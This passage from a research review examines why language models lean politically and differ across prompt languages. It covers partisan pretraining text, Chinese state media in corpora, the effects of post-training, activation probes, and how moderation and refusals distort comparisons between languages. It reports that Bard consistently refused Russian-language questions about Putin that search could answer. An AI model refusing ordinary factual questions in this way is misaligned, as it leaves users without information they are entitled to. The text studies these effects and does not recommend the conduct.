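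That argument is incomplete. If nearly everyone in one country supports public healthcare and another country is evenly divided, a text that reflects the local debate would be closer to the case in favour in the first country, even when compared only with local arguments. Fisher and colleagues describe this conflict between uniform and reflective neutrality.

The evidence so far doesn't show that models' leanings follow local opinion, as they should if models were adapting to local debate. *Clash of Languages* compared neutral points with answers from 66 countries in the World Values Survey and found no significant relationship on any of the 11 topics it could match. The languages with the most similar results also did not come from similar political cultures; the closest pair was Spanish and Russian. Weeber and colleagues found that the small differences between their five languages did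 not match those in public opinion surveys. With only 16 languages in one study and five in the other, the studies could have missed a modest relationship.

In the experiment by Helwe and colleagues, giving a model a nationality moved its answers less than half as far as changing the prompt language did. If the models were adapting to local politics, nationality would have had the larger effect, because a country identifies the relevant debate much more precisely than a language does. Translation errors may have widened the gap.

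## How much of the difference comes from training data?

A political slant in the pretraining text could explain why most models lean left. If the slant differs between languages, it could also explain why a model's answers change with the prompt language. Nobody has measured how much of either effect comes from the text. To do so, researchers would have to train the same large model several times on different corpora, which is too expensive, and most developers keep their corpora secret. Instead, researchers have trained existing models further on political text, searched public corpora for political content, and looked for signs of that content in the answers of commercial models. The most detailed evidence about differences between languages concerns Chinese.

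### Adding partisan text to a model

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Three came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and three from left-wing, non-political and right-wing Reddit forums. They then gave each version the Political Compass Test. GPT-2 generated free-text responses. RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

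The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the added text. Left-wing Reddit posts had the largest effect, taking RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. More text and longer training did not push the model to the extremes.

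The added text also changed the models' implicit lean. Feng and colleagues trained the versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. The left-leaning versions were stricter with false claims from right-wing media than with those from left-wing media, and the right-leaning versions showed the opposite pattern.

This is good evidence that training text can cause a political lean, because the versions differed only in the text they were trained on. But both models are very small by today's standards. Partisan text concentrated at the end of training may also have a different effect from the same text scattered through a huge corpus.

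### Left and right in public corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that real corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text. They sampled about 1.4 million English documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose corpora don't overlap. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral (non-political or centrist), with Gemma breaking ties.

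| Corpus | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Sample answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
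| Preferences | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining corpora, but that text is more one-sided.

These ratios depend on how accurate the classifier is. In a test on 2,923 American news articles labelled by people, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the ratios may understate the imbalance. About 94% of each pretraining corpus is neutral, so even a low error rate on neutral documents could distort the ratios in either direction. If the classifier labelled 1% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as left-leaning, they would make up about a quarter of all the documents it labelled left-leaning in that corpus.

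The researchers also checked the imbalance without the classifier, by counting articles from news outlets with a known political leaning. Left-leaning outlets again supplied more text in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb, so the direction of the imbalance is more certain than its size.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the corpora with the models on eight issues, including welfare, migration and environmental protection. GPT-5.4 mini labelled the documents for or against each position, which gave each corpus a score from −1 to +1:

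Stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

The models responded 2,160 times to each of 239 statements from European voting advice questionnaires, in 72 wordings. The researchers used these responses to calculate the models' stances on the same issues.

Across seven pairs of model and corpus, the average correlation between the model's stances and those in the corpus was 0.88. The correlation was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the versions of OLMo 3 and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The base version of OLMo 3 already had a correlation of at least 0.91, which fits the perplexity evidence that post-training has little effect on how well a model predicts each party's texts.

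The correlations are imprecise because each uses only eight issues. The one for Falcon 2 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be moderate or almost perfect. Averaging the seven results doesn't remove this uncertainty, because five come from versions of OLMo 3 and all seven use the same issues.

The result also depends on how researchers name the issues. Here is an invented example with four of them:

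| Issue | Corpus | Model |
|---|---|---|
| More welfare | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| More environmental protection | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Less migration | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Less financial regulation | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The correlation between the corpus's and the model's positions is 0.92, which is high because both lean left. If we rename the last two issues "more migration" and "more financial regulation", their scores change from negative to positive and the correlation falls to −1, although no opinion has changed. It becomes negative because the model is most left-wing on the issues where the corpus is least left-wing.

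Ceron and colleagues' list also mixes left-leaning and right-leaning policies, such as "expanded social welfare" and "restrictive migration policy". Much of the 0.88 could therefore reflect a left lean shared by the model and the corpus, even if the two don't match issue by issue.

The correlation also doesn't show that a model got its stances from its own corpus. The four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model would probably also match a corpus that its developer never used. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish a cause. They also studied only English, so the results can't explain differences between languages.

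### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used more questions and added a comparison with people. It used 32 US Supreme Court cases, and at least 1,500 Americans had given their opinion on each one. In one case, the Court ruled that states couldn't ban in-person worship during the pandemic, and 77% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats agreed.

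Eight models answered each question 30 times. The researchers also searched five public corpora for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection". Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1 to 5 on how strongly it supported the Court's decision.

The researchers had the exact pretraining corpus for only two of the eight models, both versions of OLMo. Their correlations with that corpus, an earlier version of Dolma, were 0.63 and 0.57. With 32 cases, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.8. Both models were significantly closer to the corpus than to the public, to Democrats or to Republicans.

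A shared left lean can't easily explain this result, because it should also have made the models resemble Democrats. Only Llama 3 70B correlated significantly with Democratic respondents (0.48), and this correlation did not differ significantly from its correlation with a corpus similar to its training data (0.53).

But GPT-4o also resembled three of the corpora more than it resembled any group of people. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what text it used to train GPT-4o, so this resemblance doesn't establish that the model was trained on those corpora. The rating method could also have contributed. If language models tend to interpret legal arguments in similar ways, Llama's ratings would make any corpus look more like a language model's own answers. Llama's ratings of 80 documents had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, which is low enough to allow such an effect.

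BLOOMZ, which was trained on text in many languages, had no significant correlation with three of the corpora. Xu and colleagues suggest that its non-English training text contained different political views from the English corpora, but they didn't examine that text.

### Chinese state media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough study of political text in another language. Five of its six studies are about China. The researchers combined 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

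In the first study, they searched for copies of this material among the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus of web pages. They measured how many five-word sequences two documents share. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is:

Similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

Two documents that each contain 100 sequences and share 20 of them score 0.2. The researchers counted any score of 0.2 or more as a match. When two assistants read pairs just above this threshold, one judged 86% of them to involve copying and the other 95%.

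About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, matched state-coordinated text. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Matching the corpus against Chinese Wikipedia in the same way gave 0.13%, about a twelfth of the rate for state-coordinated text. Only 12% of the documents that matched state-coordinated text came from known government or news sites. Most had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer couldn't remove them by blocking official sites.

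A public corpus doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models on, so the second study tested those models for memorised text. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and almost as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of each phrase and checked whether the models could complete it almost exactly. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a share at least as high as for the other phrases.

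The comparison phrases matter because a model could complete a stock phrase by guessing. The state-coordinated phrases were harder to guess, since only 6% of them had a single possible ending in CulturaX, compared with 44% of the comparison phrases, many of which were website disclaimers. The models had therefore probably seen the state-coordinated phrases in training, although this doesn't show that the phrases affected the models' political answers.

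### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested that effect directly. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general Chinese web text of similar length, with state-coordinated text removed

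They then trained every version on the same English instructions and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the original model after the same instruction training. The version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time.

The other two sets show how much of this is due to the scripts. General Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. Scripted articles had a stronger effect than unscripted ones on similar topics, so the effect isn't just a result of reading news about Chinese politics. After 64,000 documents, the versions answered one of the questions as follows:

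| Added text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, because the central government holds the power |
| General web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The versions did not differ this clearly on every question. All four said that Chinese local elections were fair, at least to some extent. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

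The effect was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese, and weaker still in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese than Japanese does. It also appeared in English. In this way, training data could make one model lean differently in different languages.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a given amount of text, because the scripted articles came last in training and later text tends to influence a model more. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training, though they got similar results with Llama 3.1.

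### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers tested this in late 2023 by asking GPT-3.5 questions in both languages. They translated the answers into the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which language each prompt had been in. On questions about China, they chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time.

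GPT-3.5 might be more positive about everything in Chinese, so the researchers included 191 control questions about other subjects. On these, the assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. But most assistants preferred the Chinese answer on some of these questions and the English answer on others. Chinese prompts therefore don't make every answer more positive, but they also affect answers about some subjects other than China.

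A larger test with judge models gave a similar result. Answers about China were more favourable in Chinese in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. In the fifth study, the researchers found the same tendency with 952 questions from real users about Xi or the Communist Party.

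These results are consistent with an influence from state media, but other causes could also produce them. Chinese writers may favour their government even when the state doesn't script what they write, and censorship removes some of the criticism they do write. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state control, but a patriotic blog post written voluntarily is not state control. Developers might also post-train their models differently in Chinese, or apply different refusals. The researchers concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

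The language of the training text can't explain every difference between models. DeepSeek-R1's answers about China were almost always more favourable than GPT-4o's when both models were tested in the same language, whether English or Chinese. Something else about how the two companies build their models must also matter.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extends the comparison to 37 countries. Waight and colleagues chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of an official language, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. They asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in that language and in English. A judge model chose the more favourable answer, and the researchers compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

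The less free a country's press, the more often the models were more favourable to the country in its own language. For countries with a very free press, the models gave similar results in both languages or were less favourable in the local one. The researchers suggest that competition between free media encourages negative news.

To check whether some languages simply produce more positive answers, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern generally disappeared, although languages from countries with little press freedom produced somewhat more favourable answers about China. The main result also held when the comparison language was Spanish instead of English. When it was Chinese, the result held for three of the four models, all except Claude 3 Sonnet.

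Press freedom may still not be the cause. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more text online, relative to their size. In a language with little online text, such as Turkmen, a few official sources could dominate what a model learns even if the government didn't restrict other media. Some of the chosen languages are also a loose match for their country's press. Afrikaans represents South Africa, where much of the national press publishes in English, and Hindi represents India, which has large newspapers in many other languages.

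The commercial models in these studies are now old, but Waight and colleagues have repeated three of the studies with newer models on their project site. Every newer model they tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences in wealth or the amount of text online could still explain it.

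DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine newer models in both English and Chinese. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the site, newer and larger models complete more of the state-coordinated phrases. Larger models memorise more of any text, so this doesn't necessarily mean their training data contain more state media.

### What this means for French

French is not among the 37 languages. People speak it in France, Canada, Belgium, Switzerland and much of Africa, so French text online reflects many governments and degrees of press freedom. English, Spanish and Arabic are missing too. The test also measures how favourable a model is to a government, not whether it leans left or right, so it can't explain why some models score further left in French than in English and others do the opposite.

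If France followed the pattern of other countries with a free press, models would be no more favourable to it in French than in English.

### The case for post-training

*It's the humans, not the data* argues that geopolitical bias comes from post-training rather than pretraining, and that the prompt language can then amplify it.

The Llama experiment is evidence against the strongest version of this view, because extra pretraining text alone changed the answers. But it also suggests post-training matters. When Waight and colleagues used instructions translated into Chinese for the final stage of training, the scripted articles had a smaller effect on the model's answers in Chinese.

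## Does post-training remove a political lean or hide it?

A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same design and pretraining, so any difference between them must come from post-training. Researchers can compare the two only when a developer releases both, which rules out the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The comparison also can't show which part of post-training changed the model's politics. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, went through several rounds of training on sample answers, selecting its better outputs and training on preferences, as Tam explains in *The Neutral Mask* (2026).

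### Why questionnaires work badly on base models

A base model continues text, so it may follow a political question with another question or commentary instead of an answer. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, found that "yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most likely next tokens. Weeber and colleagues left base models out of their comparison of European languages because the models didn't follow the answer format.

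Even when a base model answers, it may choose almost at random, which puts its score near the centre. Post-training will then seem to have created a lean even if it only taught the model to answer questions.

Haller and colleagues got around the format problem by showing the model 60 questions that a Swiss politician had already answered, then asking it to predict the politician's next answer. After so many examples, even a base model continues with "yes" or "no". They repeated this for 192 members of the Swiss parliament and seven statements about values, and calculated:

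Bias = average predicted probability of "yes" − share of politicians who answered "yes"

The table shows three of the statements for Llama 3.1 70B, with percentages calculated from the published bias scores.

| Statement | Politicians who agreed | Base model's average probability of "yes" | Instruction-tuned model's average probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child is best off with one parent at home full-time | 30% | 51% | 3% |
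| Digitalisation brings far more opportunities than risks | 89% | 65% | 90% |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | 49% | 46% | 30% |

On the childcare statement, post-training reversed the bias from +21 percentage points to −27. The base model's predictions averaged 55% across all questions and politicians, with a standard deviation of only 9 points, so its initial bias on childcare may reflect uncertainty about nearly every question rather than a conservative lean. Post-training made the predictions more definite, and on childcare and punishment they were more progressive than the politicians' own answers.

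Post-training didn't always shift answers to the left. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B already overestimated agreement with the claim that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures, and post-training increased the error from 12 to 32 points. Overall, Haller and colleagues found a small or moderate effect on most statements and no consistent lean in the Llama models before or after post-training.

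### Finding a political direction inside a model

Researchers can also look for politics in a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. They do this with a probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here *h* stands for the activations and *w* for the weights. If a probe has weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, a text with activations 2, 1 and 3 scores 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9, and one with activations 0, 2 and 1 scores 0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7. Researchers choose the weights so that, for example, Republican texts get high scores and Democratic texts get low ones, then test the probe on new texts. If the scores still separate the two groups, the weights describe a political direction in the model's activations.

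Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found such directions in three small chat models: Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. They prompted each model to write a statement by the US president and by each person who sat in Congress between 2019 and 2021, 552 politicians in all. They used probes to predict the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from voting records on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

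Kim and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of Llama 2's 1,024 attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. The best probes ranked unseen politicians in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.86, and most of the good probes were for heads in the middle layers. Nonlinear probes did about equally well, so a linear probe seems to capture most of the information.

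The probes were trained only on politicians, so they could have succeeded just because the model had memorized each politician's party. To check whether the probes had found something more general, Kim and colleagues applied them to statements in the style of news outlets. For Llama 2, the average of the 32 best probes had a correlation of 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant.

But a probe shows only that a model can tell the two sides apart, which isn't a political lean in itself.

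### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

Kim and colleagues studied models that had already gone through post-training, so their results don't show what it changed. Tam compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe built from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe had an AUC of 0.935, meaning it would score a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

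Tam then gave both versions the openings of 84 sentences, most of them about politics, history or science. These are some of the continuations:

| Opening | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion access in America should be | "a right, not a privilege" | Calls the topic complex and lists arguments on both sides |
| Medicare for All would | "be a disaster for the American people" | Describes the proposed reform |
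| Donald Trump's presidency was | "a disaster for the environment" | Gives the dates and a list of key aspects |
| The best way to cook a steak is | Searing it, then finishing it in the oven | Lists several popular methods |

The base model wrote partisan text, but not always for the same side. It tended to adopt whatever voice suited the opening it was given, even writing as "we" when the sentence began with the American Civil Liberties Union. After post-training, the model consistently gave balanced answers to political openings.

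The probe's scores also moved closer together. They ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 in the base model and from −0.011 to 0.388 in the instruction-tuned one, so the range shrank more than fourfold. The range depends on the two most extreme openings, which were about the conservative Heritage Foundation and the ACLU. The standard deviation, which takes all 84 openings into account, fell slightly more than threefold, from 0.235 to 0.07.

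The probe can still tell the parties apart in the instruction-tuned model, so post-training didn't erase the model's knowledge of partisanship. Tam concludes that it disconnected this knowledge from what the model writes. The evidence about the model before post-training is weaker, because Tam trained the probe only on the instruction-tuned version. The base model may represent the parties along a different direction, so its probe scores can't be read as left or right. Training a second probe on the base model would show whether the direction stayed the same.

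The narrower range may not be specific to politics either. Tam also used a *sparse autoencoder* to break the activations down into recurring features, and found 706 different features across the 84 openings in the base model but only 244 in the instruction-tuned one. If post-training makes the model treat every opening as a request for a structured, informative answer, its activations will become more alike in general. Comparing the political direction with directions for unrelated properties would show whether the political one changed more.

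Even in the instruction-tuned model, this probe's score is a poor measure of political lean. The model's answers averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although they didn't favour Republicans. About two thirds of that figure is a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Some of the rest comes from a feature for formal writing with numbered points, which the probe had learned to treat as Republican because Republicans used it more often in the tweets.

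These results come from one small model released in 2024, and they don't show that it has a hidden preference for either party. Post-training hid a lean only if the model still favours one side in some other task, such as rating CVs or politicians.

### Political training in English affects other languages

Developers do much of their post-training in English, so it matters whether political changes made in English carry over to other languages. Weeber and colleagues tested this by giving two instruction-tuned models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, a political lean. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos in seven countries. Each statement appeared twice, once with each order of the answer options, which gave 20,000 examples. In the left-wing training set, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing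 ones. The right-wing set reversed this.

The training method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely:

Margin = β × [log(new ÷ old probability of preferred answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of rejected answer)]

Loss = −log σ(margin)

The function σ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, β controls how strongly the margin affects the loss, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Suppose β = 1, "agree" is the preferred answer, and both answers start at 50%. The margin is then 0 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.69. If training raises "agree" to 80% and lowers "disagree" to 20%, the loss falls to 0.22.

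Weeber and colleagues then tested the models in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian on the 239 statements from their earlier comparison. On most issues, the answers moved in the intended direction in all five languages. The shift was much larger after right-wing training because the models had started on the left. After training, Phi's answers did not differ significantly between languages, and Llama's did so only on welfare after right-wing training.

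The test and the training used the same question templates, so the models might only have learned how to answer that kind of question. To check, the researchers asked the models for short opinionated texts on four issues. Almost all versions still wrote left-leaning texts, but the left-trained ones leaned furthest left and the right-trained ones leaned left the least, so the training affected free text too.

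English training also reduced the share of usable answers, more in French than in English. The share was 99% in English and 98% in French for the six original models, but 96% and 87% for the four politically trained versions. Part of the drop may come from comparing different sets of models. Weeber and colleagues suggest that training only in English may also make a model more likely to answer in English when asked in French.

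If ordinary post-training carries over in the same way, a model's French answers could lean in one direction because of English examples. This would help explain why models lean in a similar direction in all five languages. It wouldn't explain the differences between languages, because an equal shift leaves the gap unchanged. If a model scores −0.4 in English and −0.3 in French, and post-training moves both by −0.2, the gap is still 0.1. A gap must come from something that affects the languages unequally, such as different pretraining text, post-training in other languages, or moderation.

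Changes to a model's political lean may carry over less evenly between more distant languages. When Waight and colleagues trained a model on Chinese news scripts, the effect was stronger in Chinese than in the other languages. Weeber and colleagues cite earlier work by Choenni and colleagues in which training changed cultural values by different amounts across twelve languages.

### Further left, more neutral or unchanged?

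Studies disagree about which way post-training moves a model. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* summarises earlier work as showing that base models start near the centre and that instruction tuning moves them left. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that studies focused on the United States found a stronger left lean after instruction tuning. This may be because the people who write and rate training examples tend to be young, educated and liberal, an explanation that Weeber and colleagues attribute to Santurkar and colleagues.

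*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* argues against pretraining data as the cause because Chinese and Western models give similar answers when prompted in German. This argument depends on the developers having used different data. But the public pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined had almost identical political profiles, so similar web text could make models from different countries alike before any post-training.

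Other studies find mainly that post-training makes models more neutral. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, showed models posts by politicians from 23 countries, all in English, and asked whether they supported the position in each post, opposed it, were neutral or weren't sure. The share of neutral answers rose in all three pairs of models:

- from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B
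- from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B
- from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen 2.5 14B

Neutral answers were still a minority, and most of the instruction-tuned models that Osman and colleagues tested supported posts by Democrats more than posts by Republicans. A model can therefore become more neutral and still lean left when it takes a side.

Post-training can make a model both more neutral and more left-leaning. In this invented example, a base model gives 48 left-wing, 42 right-wing and 10 neutral answers, and its instruction-tuned version gives 50, 20 and 30. The number of neutral answers triples, but the gap between left-wing and right-wing answers grows from 6 to 30.

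| Measure | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers | 10% | 30% | More neutral |
| Left-wing share of answers that take a side | 53% | 71% | Further left |
| More common side | Left | Left | No change |

A questionnaire without a neutral option can't detect the change in the first row. Tam argues that the left lean in earlier studies may come from this format, because the same models qualify their answers when the format allows it. The format can't be the whole explanation, since Röttger and colleagues found that models' free texts were closer to Democrats' positions on most of the issues they compared.

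The finding that post-training changes little also depends on the measure. Ceron and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo 3, from the base model to the finished assistant, on eight policy issues. The stances had the same direction at every stage and differed only in strength. The base model's stances already correlated closely with those in its pretraining data, but two of the eight weren't significantly different from zero.

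The correlation between a model's stances before and after post-training doesn't show whether they became stronger. If a base model has stances of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 on three issues and post-training triples them to 0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the lean is three times as strong. The near-perfect correlation between base and instruction-tuned models in Lerner and Yvon's perplexity scores therefore doesn't rule out a change in strength. Post-training that "changes little" by this measure may still have strengthened a model's views while preserving their pattern.

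### The effect depends on the training examples

Differences in measurement don't explain everything, because post-training itself varies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two public sets of sample answers and tracked the models' stances throughout training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

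Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised Llama 3 3B's average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and most of this change happened within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, hardly changed neutrality (+0.01) but made the same model more supportive of immigration (+0.15). Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat increased neutrality because its answers come from GPT-3.5, which often responded neutrally or declined to take a side.

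Post-training made the WildChat version neutral and moved the Alpaca version left, so neither result can be generalized to post-training as a whole.

The next stage, training on preferences, usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express similar views, so training on them does little to change the model's own. But on climate change, the methods SimPO and PPO raised support by 0.27 and 0.20 respectively, while DPO raised it by only 0.01 with the same preference data. DPO can still change a model's politics when the preferred and rejected answers clearly disagree, as they did in the experiment by Weeber and colleagues.

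Some shifts may have nothing to do with political content. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) compared four models before and after further training and found that their scores often changed significantly whatever the new data were about. Mistral's scores changed in every task. Learning to give shorter or firmer answers could change a model's scores even if the new data contained no political text.

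Pretraining can also influence a model during post-training. Many developers use a *reward model*, which scores answers so that the chatbot learns to give the kind people prefer. They usually build the reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten public reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

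The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. In one pair of models with the same developer and preference data, the Llama-based model's top answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model's was "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original base models.

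Neither word is left-wing or right-wing, so this isn't evidence of a political lean. But if reward models inherit political associations in the same way, a chatbot could acquire a lean during post-training that came from the reward model's pretraining, not from the human raters or the chatbot's own pretraining. Researchers comparing the chatbot's base and instruction-tuned versions would attribute that lean to post-training.

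## Can the effects of moderation be told apart from those of training data?

A chatbot may answer the same political question differently in two languages because the model learned from different texts in each. It may also be that the answers would have been similar, but moderation blocked more of them in one language. A user sees only the final answers, which can be identical under either explanation.

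Suppose a model drafts 100 answers about a government in each of two languages, half favourable and half critical. Moderation changes nothing in language A, but in language B it replaces 80% of the critical drafts with refusals. That leaves 50 favourable answers and 10 critical ones, so the favourable share of the visible answers in language B rises from 50% to 83% (50 of 60). The model then looks much friendlier to the government in language B, even though its drafts were evenly split in both languages.

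Training data could produce the same answers. Suppose the model was trained on more favourable texts in language B, so that 83 of its 100 drafts are favourable, and moderation blocks about 40% of drafts regardless of their content.

| | Language A | Language B, uneven moderation | Language B, different training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts: favourable, critical | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 83, 17 |
| Blocked: favourable, critical | 0, 0 | 0, 40 | 33, 7 |
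| Visible: favourable, critical | 50, 50 | 50, 10 | 50, 10 |
| Refusals | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Moderation can also hide a real difference between languages. If only 30 of the drafts in language B were favourable and moderation blocked 40 of the 70 critical ones, the visible answers would split evenly, as they do in language A.

The word "draft" is literal when a filter checks a finished answer. A model trained to refuse never writes the blocked answer, so its "draft" is what it would have written without that training.

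### What refusals could be hiding

Researchers can't see the drafts, but they can count the refusals, and this limits how large or small the true gap can be. They calculate the favourable share twice, assuming first that every refusal replaced a critical draft and then that every refusal replaced a favourable one:

Lowest possible share = favourable answers / all requests

Highest possible share = (favourable answers + refusals) / all requests

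In language B, the share could be anywhere from 50% (50/100) to 90% (90/100). Language A has no refusals, so its share is 50%. The true gap is therefore between 0 and 40 points, which is consistent with both explanations in the table.

The width of the range equals the refusal rate. When researchers compare two languages, the range for the gap between them is as wide as the two refusal rates combined. With few refusals, the range can be narrow enough to be useful. If language B had 70 favourable answers, 20 critical ones and 10 refusals, its true share of favourable answers would be between 70% and 80%, and the gap between the languages would be at least 20 points. Refusals could not have created that gap, though other effects of post-training could.

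When a model refuses often, the range of possible gaps between its votes in two languages is too wide to show much. In the Swiss referendum experiment, Grok refused at least 50% of the time in French and 22% in German with the longer texts, so the range for the gap between its French and German votes is at least 72 percentage points wide.

The calculation also treats every visible answer as complete. If a chatbot leaves out an accusation or evades the question, its answer counts as favourable or neutral even though moderation may have shaped it.

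### Refusals in different languages

Google's Bard is one of the clearest early examples of language-dependent refusals. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) compared Bard, ChatGPT and Bing Chat in Russian, Ukrainian and English, using questions about Vladimir Putin's government, its opponents, and American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Putin, even when Google Search could find the information, so a lack of Russian text is unlikely to explain the refusals.

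According to leaks from the Russian technology company Yandex, the Russian authorities had issued censorship guidelines. Bard's behaviour generally matched them. This doesn't show that Google followed them, since a cautious rule against discussing Putin in Russian could have had much the same effect. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini.

The form of a refusal can give some evidence of where it came from. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used the descriptions of political figures that Buyl and colleagues had collected, limiting them to 2,371 people directly involved in politics, such as politicians, diplomats and activists. The 14 models included two versions of Gemini, and each answered in whichever of the six UN languages it supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals, which the researchers sorted into three types:

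- error messages from the service, with no answer
- canned refusals, where the same text appears in response to many different requests
- generated refusals, which the model words for itself

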